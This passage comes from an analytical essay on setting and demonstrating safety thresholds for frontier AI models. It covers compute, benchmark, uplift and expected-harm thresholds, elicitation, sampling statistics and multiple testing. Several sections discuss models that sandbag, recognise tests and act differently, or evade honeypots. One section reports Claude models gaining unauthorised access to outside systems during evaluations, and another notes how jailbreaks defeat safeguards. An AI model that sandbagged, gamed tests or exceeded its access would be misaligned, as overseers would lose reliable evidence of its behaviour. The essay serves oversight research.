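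METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes a score more informative by tying it to the time human experts need for the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the framework as a template and does not endorse its thresholds. One tier applies when a model succeeds 50% of the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Testers can extend this scale with harder tasks when models solve the old ones. At a 50% success rate, an attacker who can make three independent attempts at a task has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attack that requires five such tasks in a row, without retries, succeeds only about 3% of the time. The same score can therefore indicate a serious threat or a weak one, depending on whether a failed attempt alerts the target.

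OpenAI's November 2026 proposal uses a much more general score. It would base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln p)

so a perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI calls this its "closest approximation of model IQ". It could give an early warning, since a developer can measure it during training. But companies would have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen, and on a correction for the different ways they split text into tokens. Perplexity also cannot show whether a model is any good at hacking.

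#### Described levels of ability

Most thresholds in company frameworks are written as descriptions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways". It is more specific about cybersecurity, where a model can reach Critical through unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", as Astra did, or by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

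That requirement is much closer to the actual danger than a benchmark score, but someone has to judge whether a model meets it. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1, 2026, it described experts testing the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox (the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer) and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. Someone still had to decide whether this and the other evidence amounted to "many" systems, and a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have waited for more evidence.

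Precise conditions can also miss part of the danger. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating" attacks. A model might make human hackers vastly more productive well before it can replace them, and this wording might not cover that. I think this is the best argument for adding an uplift test.

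Descriptions also become outdated, though more slowly than scores. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, long before any model came near these levels. By August 2026 the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Similarly, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

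#### Uplift over a baseline

An uplift requirement compares people who have the model with people who don't. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives a typical threshold: whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic applied much the same test to Claude Opus 4.

"Significantly" can describe an absolute or a relative increase. A model that raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% adds two percentage points and triples the risk. It would fail a rule that forbids doubling the risk but pass one that allows an increase of up to five percentage points.

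The baseline is an even bigger problem, because it rises as new models are released. Suppose that 2% of novices succeed at some dangerous task using only the internet, and a rule forbids any model that raises the success rate by more than three percentage points above what people can already achieve. Five models are then released, each adding two points to the one before. All five pass, and the success rate is now 12%. A regulator can prevent this by freezing the baseline at a date before capable models existed, but developers will then complain, with some justification, that their model is being blamed for help that anyone can get elsewhere.

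#### Expected harm

The last form directly limits expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes close to this in its cyber threshold. A model reaches that threshold, roughly, when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional expected harm. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a similar quantity against the model's benefits.

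In principle, expected harm is the right thing to limit, because it accounts for the number of users, the strength of the safeguards and the severity of an attack, all of which the other forms leave out. But it is hard to estimate. Suppose a model raises the success rate of some attack by one percentage point, and each success kills 1,000 people. With ten attempts a year, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If the true number of attempts could be anywhere from one to 100, the expected harm could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 deaths, and no test of the model will narrow that range. A developer who needs a low estimate can argue that there will be few attempts, and a regulator would find it hard to prove otherwise.

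### How hard must the tester push?

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A capability threshold means little unless the rule specifies the elicitation. A chatbot that refuses to try may meet the requirement "the model cannot build a working exploit", but the same model may fail it once testers remove its refusals and give it a debugger and a hundred attempts. OpenAI's published ExploitBench results for Astra, for example, come from the version it offers to approved cyber defenders, not the default one.

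A usable rule would specify at least the version of the model, the tools, the compute allowed for each attempt, the number of attempts and how skilled the testers must be. METR's template calls for state-of-the-art elicitation. This standard has the advantage of rising as elicitation methods improve, but a developer and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is. The Frontier Model Forum adds that testers should distinguish between a model that can't do a task and one that refuses to, since the next jailbreak may overcome the refusal.

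How much effort is reasonable depends on how close the model might be to the line. The Forum describes three kinds of assessment:

- Relative assessments compare the model's scores with those of a model already judged safe enough.
- Bottleneck assessments test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- Threat simulations have people work through a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

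The Forum considers the comparison of scores usually sufficient for a model well behind the frontier. If every model had to undergo a threat simulation, most of the simulations would be unnecessary.

The rule also has to specify when to test. In METR's template, the developer runs light tests each time effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools. Growing a model from the European threshold of 10^25 to the Californian threshold of 10^26 takes a little over three doublings, so the developer would test at least three times on the way. The developer also runs full assessments before release and, for the most capable models, generally every six months.

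Even good testers will miss some ability, and models improve between tests. A safety margin allows for this by making the developer act before the measured result reaches the threshold. For METR's eight-hour tier, the developer should act at four hours if it thinks outsiders with better tools could get the model to complete tasks twice as long as its own testers can. If it thinks they could triple the length, it should act at two hours and 40 minutes. Choosing the factor is mostly guesswork, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the developer's testers found everything the model can do.

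A company can also build in a margin by shifting the burden of proof. In late 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It went further on August 7, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI reached a firm conclusion 25 days later, and a rule that applied only to models known to be Critical would not have required these precautions in the meantime.

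Widening the margin also has a drawback, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer at lower levels of ability and makes more harmless models wait for safeguards they don't need. I would still accept that drawback when a model first encounters a threshold like Critical, because the theft or misuse of a model may be irreversible, unlike a few weeks' delay.

### What follows when a model crosses the line

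Astra's case shows roughly what happens when a model crosses a trigger. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, tested its safeguards, and at first limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The company had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but that was after a separate incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some larger training runs waited longer, and OpenAI restarted the biggest on August 28, before it released Astra.

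A stricter consequence is a commitment to stop. Anthropic's original 2023 policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each, and the company promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has one section of recommendations for the whole industry, others on the company's own safety goals and risk reports, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, keeps that structure.

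*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company won't follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. They can both be right, since the old promise would probably not have held under pressure, but people still made plans around it. For certification, this means a regulator cannot count on a company to enforce a stop that would make it fall behind rivals. Laws like California's, which punish a developer for breaking its own framework, make promising such a stop even less attractive.

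OpenAI makes the competitive argument openly. It says that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, at a real cost, without knowing whether other companies held themselves to comparable standards. It proposes a series of shared thresholds, with all developers showing sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first test would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. The proposal would make the consequence of reaching a threshold credible only if someone could check OpenAI's rivals too.

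### Classified thresholds

Most developers cannot read the threshold under Executive Order 14409, a difficulty that is not inherent in any of the five forms. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models by August 1, 2026 and showed it to selected companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out, and that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

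Some secrecy may be justified, because developers cannot train on a test they have never seen, and a detailed list of the attacks that worry the NSA would help attackers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government has little to hide so far, because the science is young, and that the review mainly gives officials a head start on new cyber capabilities. If that is right, the framework isn't really a certification standard, but a company whose model is reviewed still has to plan its release around it.

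Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since they have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

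De Mooy proposes publishing an unclassified equivalent of the threshold. The precedent is export control, where for decades the government published the encryption key length, in bits, at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of cyber ability that lead to review, or a computing threshold, and keep the test questions classified. A developer should be able to predict before the end of a training run whether the government will want to review the model. De Mooy would also let the model go ahead when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

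I think this is clearly better than the present arrangement, but the comparison with encryption is slightly too favorable. An engineer chooses the length of a key and knows it exactly, whereas a developer doesn't choose how good a model will be at hacking and finds out only by testing. The public part would therefore have to be either a compute figure, which is certain but crude, or a description, which is relevant but vague. A small company could at least use either one to decide whether to consult a lawyer.

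### One model, four cyberattack requirements

An imaginary model was trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and solves 76% of a public set of hacking tasks. Working alone for a week, it breaks into two of ten hardened systems through previously unknown flaws. In a trial with moderately skilled people, 30% of those using the model build a working exploit, compared with 12% of those using ordinary tools. Four regulators have each written a requirement about cyberattacks.

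| Requirement | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: "Developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for cyber risk." | No duty to test | Using the EU's 10^25 |
| Benchmark: "The model must solve less than half of the public tasks." | Fails | Using new tasks, if it solves only 45% of them |
| Described level: "The model must not break into many hardened systems without human help." | Passes, if two is not "many" | Replacing "many" with "any", or testing for a month |
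| Uplift: "The model must not more than double the share of people who build a working exploit." | Fails, at 2.5 times | Giving the comparison group last year's model, if 24% of them then succeed |

Every row describes the same model. Its failure on the benchmark may be partly due to contamination, which the new tasks would reveal. Its pass on the described level depends on one adjective and a week's testing budget. The uplift result is probably the most worrying, because it concerns existing people who would use the model as soon as it was released, but it also disappears if the developer is allowed to choose the baseline.

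A sensible regulator would combine these requirements, using compute as a simple first screen and then testing the abilities of models above the threshold. The threshold would have to be low enough to catch the models that need testing. If the first requirement had been the screen, nobody would have had to run the other three tests on this model.

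## What does it take to demonstrate one safety property?

Once a regulator has worded a requirement, the developer has to produce evidence that its model meets it. The easiest requirement to test is a limit on how often something goes wrong, such as "the model reveals private customer data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests". A tester can make such requests many times and count the failures. Even then, the number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter, and calculating that number depends on assumptions that rarely hold for AI models.

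### The 3/n rule

If a model fails a fraction p of the time and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Reaching higher confidence or allowing one failure takes more trials. The table gives rounded figures.

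| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, no failures, 95% confidence | Trials, no failures, 99% confidence | Trials, at most one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |

The 95% confidence level means that a model that fails more often than the limit allows will pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that a model which passed is safe is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test.

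Good models can fail the test too. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Running 4,700 trials and tolerating one failure cuts the risk of false failure to about 8%. The tester has to choose between these designs before starting, because a developer who can extend the run after a bad result will eventually get a better-looking one. (Testing several properties calls for a further correction.)

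These numbers are discouraging for rare but severe harms. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could fail 100 times a day and still meet a limit of 1 in 100,000. That many failures may be tolerable if each one leaks a phone number, but not if each one gives out a working weapon design. Trials with people are too small to demonstrate limits that low. Even if none of the 77 novices who used AI in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had finished the core tasks, the rule could not have excluded a true success rate of up to about 4%.

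### Where the assumptions fail

The rule applies to real use only if the trials resemble it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. Testers can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from the set. Suppose 1% of real requests are unlike anything in the test, and the model fails on 10% of those. Those requests alone produce an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, however many trials the model passed.

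Long conversations are one likely gap in testing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic, in its advice on building evaluations, warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. A test made of single questions would miss that failure.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found four in total, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, although the models' conduct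 is the same. Most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave the model no opportunity to fail in this way. The first search had also missed some relevant transcripts. If a tester detects only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials with no detected failures doubles to 6/n.

All four incidents came from evaluations that one partner had built, which illustrates the problem with independence. Testers often write a few scenarios and generate many variations of each, and a model that passes one variation will probably pass the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

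effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variations per scenario and r is the correlation between their results. With 100 scenarios, 30 variations of each and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 770 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. If the variations of each scenario always pass or fail together, the 3,000 trials provide as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%.

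Attackers are a separate problem because they choose their requests and reuse the ones that work. If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 random variations of a harmful request, an attacker who tries variations at random has a 95% chance of getting through within 3,000 attempts, and a skilled one will need far fewer. Once somebody publishes a reliable jailbreak, the failure rate for everyone who copies it may be close to 100%. Supporting a claim about safeguards against misuse therefore requires a search for the worst case. If a skilled team finds no way through in a month, that is useful evidence, but the 3/n rule can't convert it into a failure rate.

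### Lower and upper bounds on ability

Ceilings on capability raise the same difficulty. A successful test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, but a ceiling needs an upper bound. The model's ability is its highest success rate over every elicitation method that anyone could use, while a test finds the highest rate over the methods the tester tried. Repeating the test measures the success rates of those methods more precisely but provides no information about the others.

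A test can greatly understate what a model can do with better tools. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model new supporting tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A regulator with a ceiling of 50% would have passed the model on the first result, and the model would later have exceeded the ceiling without any change to its weights. A finding that a model is under a ceiling should therefore be dated.

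Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities as long as it relies on observed behaviour. This is logically right, but they allow an important exception for misuse, where a tester only needs to find everything that attackers could get the model to do. Testers have some advantages over attackers, since they can use versions without safety training and train a model specifically for the dangerous task. If they try thoroughly under those conditions and still can't get the model to do the task, that is decent evidence that amateurs couldn't either. It is much weaker evidence about a hostile state, which may have better experts. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals the weights, so an upper bound argued in this way depends on the separate claim that the weights are secure.

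The exception doesn't help for a model that might act against its developers, because the model may use abilities that no human managed to bring out. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. Extra training can overcome sandbagging when testers have examples of the right answers, but they have none for a kind of attack that nobody has discovered yet.

Rules that apply during training also depend on a forecast. Developers usually look for a weaker "precursor" skill that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both skills may appear between one test and the next, or that a single improvement may produce both at once. This is a problem for the scheme in *Certified Safe*, where a regulator relies on checkpoints to decide whether to pause a training run.

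Developments since 2024 mostly support the pessimistic view. Outside reviewers with much better access still struggle to say whether a model has crossed a given threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR's review of Anthropic's previous risk report (2026) had found that the section on the same danger did not adequately support its conclusion.

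Falling scores are ambiguous too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of biological tests, and worries about sandbagging. The drop could equally reflect a small loss of ability or noise, and the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Models that recognise tests

A test of a propensity has to reproduce the conditions of real use. This gets harder as models improve at spotting artificial conditions, and a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously fake to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the clues, such as inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that look planted to test a particular behaviour.

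In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and only the unrecognised trials are informative. If it recognises a share q of n trials, the limit after a clean run is

3 / (n × (1 − q))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no limit. Testers can't simply measure the recognition rate and correct for it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. OpenAI's system card reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi notes that the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes silently.

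Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluation is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. This may be because a model treats a warning in an artificial exercise as part of the puzzle. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the model's guess about the purpose of the test accounts for some of the gap. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were useful for ranking models. But a ranking isn't enough for certification, because a requirement sets an absolute limit.

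Anthropic's four cyber incidents show that a model's conduct in a supposed simulation can matter in itself. During the evaluations, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Any argument for discounting bad behaviour because the model was told it was in an exercise has to account for what happens when that information is wrong.

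Some testers use honeypots, which are situations where a model could apparently do harm without being caught. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots can demonstrate misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment, because a model that does no harm may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. "Never" seems too strong for a varied set of realistic honeypots given to a model that shows little sign of recognising them, but that condition is becoming harder to meet with the newest models.

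### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to argue for a propensity claim. Its misalignment section makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later ones cover known misalignment, unknown misalignment and the measures that would limit the harm.

The third claim is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the models in question were trained, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates the danger no lower than "unlikely" in any of the four, and only "somewhat unlikely" in two. Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But experience with earlier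 models and the alignment assessment presumably both rely on observed behaviour, so both could be weakened if models often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic lists that possibility among the section's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than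 the public evidence suggested.

A certifier would have to treat the two halves of this verdict separately. METR thinks the models probably met the requirement that catastrophic risk is low, but the report fell well short of showing that the model is not misaligned. A conclusion that depends on limited ability also needs an upper bound on that ability, and it weakens with every stronger model. Two weeks later, METR published a review that raised doubts about the early-warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that limited ability may not support a low-risk conclusion for long.

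Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report and did not examine the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. A certifier would want more access, but the criticism is still informative because the reviewers read the company's best case and found it insufficient.

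### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof could avoid the problem of sampling because it covers every input at once. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. A proof that no prompt makes the model do a certain thing would hold even if an attacker wrote the prompt or the model could recognise tests.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that proof has an absolute limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million random bits have high complexity. Hasan encodes one interaction as a string x, made up of the input, the system's output and the policy it must follow, and writes P(x) for "the output satisfies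 the policy". The theorem concerns any fixed system of proof whose proofs a computer can list and which never proves anything false. For every sufficiently large n, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose, for contradiction, that the system could prove such a statement for some very large n. Then a short program could list all the proofs, stop at the first one of this form and print its x. The program needs only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to write down n. It is therefore a description of x much shorter than n bits, although the system has proved that no such description exists.

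The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. The argument never uses P(x). Without P(x), the theorem reduces to Gregory Chaitin's 1974 result that a proof system cannot show particular strings to be very complex. Proving that an interaction complies with a policy doesn't require proving that it is complex.

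If a self-driving car's policy says that the chosen speed must not exceed 100 km/h, the verifier only has to compare one number with 100, however complex the camera image the car receives. It can therefore certify every compliant interaction. More generally, whenever a computer can check a policy by a calculation that always finishes, an ordinary system of arithmetic can prove every true case. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, but this would also be impossible for some outputs if the broader conclusion held and the checker used one fixed system. The theorem gives regulators no reason to abandon proof, and it doesn't address the guarantee that certification usually needs, which covers all of a model's future outputs.

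Meanwhile, proving properties of ordinary software has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs, into exact specifications. It then wrote the proofs, and a separate program called Rocq checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each of the 239 entry points they cover.

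The work revealed faults that years of testing had missed. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Украина, describes a flaw in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Random testing would be very unlikely to find such a case.

Each proof has a narrow scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), it guarantees that a program will exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled environment of Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library could meet that standard and still compute the wrong answer. Anthropic stresses that verified software is not free of bugs.

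Claude wrote these proofs about conventional code, and they prove nothing about Claude's own behaviour. "The program does not crash" has an exact meaning, and programmers wrote the code in steps that a proof can follow. A limit on the help a model gives novices with biological weapons lacks such an exact meaning, and a language model computes its answers from billions of learned numbers that no programmer arranged into steps like these. Researchers have proved narrower properties of neural networks, for example that small changes to an input will not alter the output. But Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even for ordinary applications, someone must first specify how the software should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

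Proof looks more promising for the systems around a model. Developers could try to verify the code that isolates it from the internet, or the code that sends every request through a classifier, but not that the classifier judges requests correctly. Anthropic has also released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. This would help an outside evaluator, who normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as normal operation. With that overhead, a certifier might check a random sample of replies. A valid proof would confirm which model wrote a reply, but not that the reply was safe.

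## What changes when many properties must be shown at once?

A longer list of requirements makes it harder for a safe model to pass, but it doesn't have to make it easier for an unsafe one if the regulator requires a pass on every test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for ordinary goods. The paper's example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards in an American specification, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds and 15,000 cycles of abrasion. Berger's rule is to test the fabric against each standard separately and accept it only if it passes all nine tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

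### Passing every test

Suppose that each safety test wrongly passes a violating model at most 5% of the time, and that a model violates one of 20 requirements. To be certified, the model must pass the test for that requirement, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other 19 tests can only lower that figure. The limit on false certification is therefore 5% regardless of the number of requirements.

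The argument also works when the tests are correlated, which matters because nobody knows how the results of 20 safety tests depend on one another. Berger shows that the worst case is a product that just misses one standard and easily meets all the others. A model that just misses two standards has only a 0.25% chance of passing if the tests are independent.

A longer list of requirements can still raise the share of certified models that are unsafe, because there are more requirements a model can violate. Suppose a typical model has a 2% chance of violating each requirement, and a compliant model passes each test 95% of the time. If everything is independent, about 0.4% of models certified against four requirements violate at least one of them, compared with about 2.1% of models certified against 20. This doesn't favor the shorter list, because about 28% of the models it certifies would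 violate at least one of the 16 requirements it leaves out.

The chance of wrongly failing a safe model rises quickly with the number of tests. A safe model that passes each test with probability 0.95 passes all of four independent tests 81% of the time (0.95^4) and all of 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20). For a safe model to pass all 20 tests 95% of the time, each test must fail it no more than once in 390 attempts.

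Running more trials and allowing one failure helps with a single test, but it helps far more with 20. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 5,000 for every property, and a model fails 1 time in 100,000, which is 20 times better than it needs to be. With 15,000 trials per property and no failures allowed, the model passes a single test 86% of the time, four tests 55% of the time and all 20 tests 5% of the time. If the tester runs about 23,700 trials per property and allows one failure in each test, the chance of false certification is still capped at 5%, but the model passes all 20 tests 61% of the time. The total rises from 300,000 trials to about 474,000, which seems a reasonable increase to avoid rejecting nearly every good model.

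Combining the same results in a better way probably wouldn't help. Berger shows that, under certain conditions, no other rule in a broad class rejects fewer good products at the same risk to the consumer. A regulator with a long list of properties has to obtain more evidence, accept weaker evidence for each property, or reject more safe models.

### A fixed budget of 60,000 trials

Suppose the developer can run 60,000 trials in total and the model never fails. By the 3/n rule, the limit on each property's failure rate depends only on how many trials test that property.

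| | 4 properties | 20 properties |
|---|---|---|
| Trials per property | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Limit on each failure rate, with 95% confidence in each | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit on each failure rate, with 95% confidence in all of them together | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 500 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% allowance for error equally among the properties. With N trials in total and K properties, the limit becomes

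K × ln(K / 0.05) / N

For 20 properties, each limit gets an allowance of 0.25%. This replaces the 3 in the uncorrected rule with ln(400), or about 6, which doubles the limit.

The right row depends on what the certificate claims. If it gives a single verdict that the model meets every requirement, the middle row is enough, because Berger's argument applies. A regulator that publishes 20 separate limits and claims 95% confidence that all of them are right needs the last row.

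A partial certificate needs the correction too. If a developer narrows the planned use to avoid a requirement the model failed, as *Certified Safe* allows, the regulator is choosing the requirements after seeing the results, and Berger's protection no longer applies. If the tests are independent, a model that narrowly violates all 20 requirements has a 64% chance of passing at least one by luck, and a certificate for the requirements it passed would be false.

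A budget of 60,000 clean trials also doesn't account for false failures. The model that fails 1 time in 100,000 has a 55% chance of getting through 60,000 trials without a failure, however the tester divides them among properties. Moving from four properties to 20 on a fixed budget makes each limit five times weaker but leaves this model's chance of failing the test unchanged.

The trials don't have to be divided equally. A regulator that cares most about four of the 20 properties could give those four half of the trials. The limit would then be 1 in 2,500 for each of the four and 1 in 625 for each of the other 16. That may be sensible, but somebody has to choose the four before testing starts.

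Readers can rarely make any of these calculations from published evaluations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics.

### Trying again after a failure

The 5% limit on false certification is for one attempt. If a developer can resubmit a violating model, and each attempt uses fresh trials, the chance that it passes at least once in n attempts is up to

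1 − 0.95^n

That comes to 23% after five attempts, 40% after ten and just over half after 14.

A ban on resubmission would be harsh, since 64% of safe models would fail at least one of 20 tests on the first attempt. Allowing one retake of any failed test would raise a safe model's chance of passing all 20 from 36% to 95%, but it would also nearly double the limit on false certification, to 9.75%. Lowering the limit for each attempt to 2.5% would bring the overall limit back to just under 5%, though the tests would have to be longer.

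To allow any number of attempts, the regulator can halve the allowance each time, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, then 0.625% and so on. The sum never exceeds 5%. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, the first attempt takes about 3,700 clean trials and each later one takes about 700 more than the last. An honest developer that fails through bad luck can manage a second attempt, but retrying in the hope of a lucky pass takes more trials each time. This only works if the regulator knows about every attempt. A company that privately runs the official test ten times and submits the best result has made ten attempts, even if it reports only one.

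Most developers will change the model before resubmitting it, as a regulator should want, but the passes from the earlier round were for a different model. If the developer has to repeat all 20 tests after every change, a safe model with a 36% chance of passing each round needs 2.8 rounds on average. At 60,000 trials per round, that is about 167,000 trials.

### When a fix for one property harms another

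The evidence suggests that repeating all the tests is reasonable even when the developer has fixed only one thing. K properties form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four properties form 6 pairs and 20 form 190. Improving privacy may affect fairness differently from how improving fairness affects privacy, so each pair has two possible side effects, which makes 380 for 20 properties.

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for such side effects in 32 models modified to reduce a safety, fairness or privacy risk. They measured the other risks before and after the modification, which gave 166 usable comparisons. The other risk got significantly worse in 83 comparisons, got better in 45, and showed no clear change in 38. At their 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about eight significant results.

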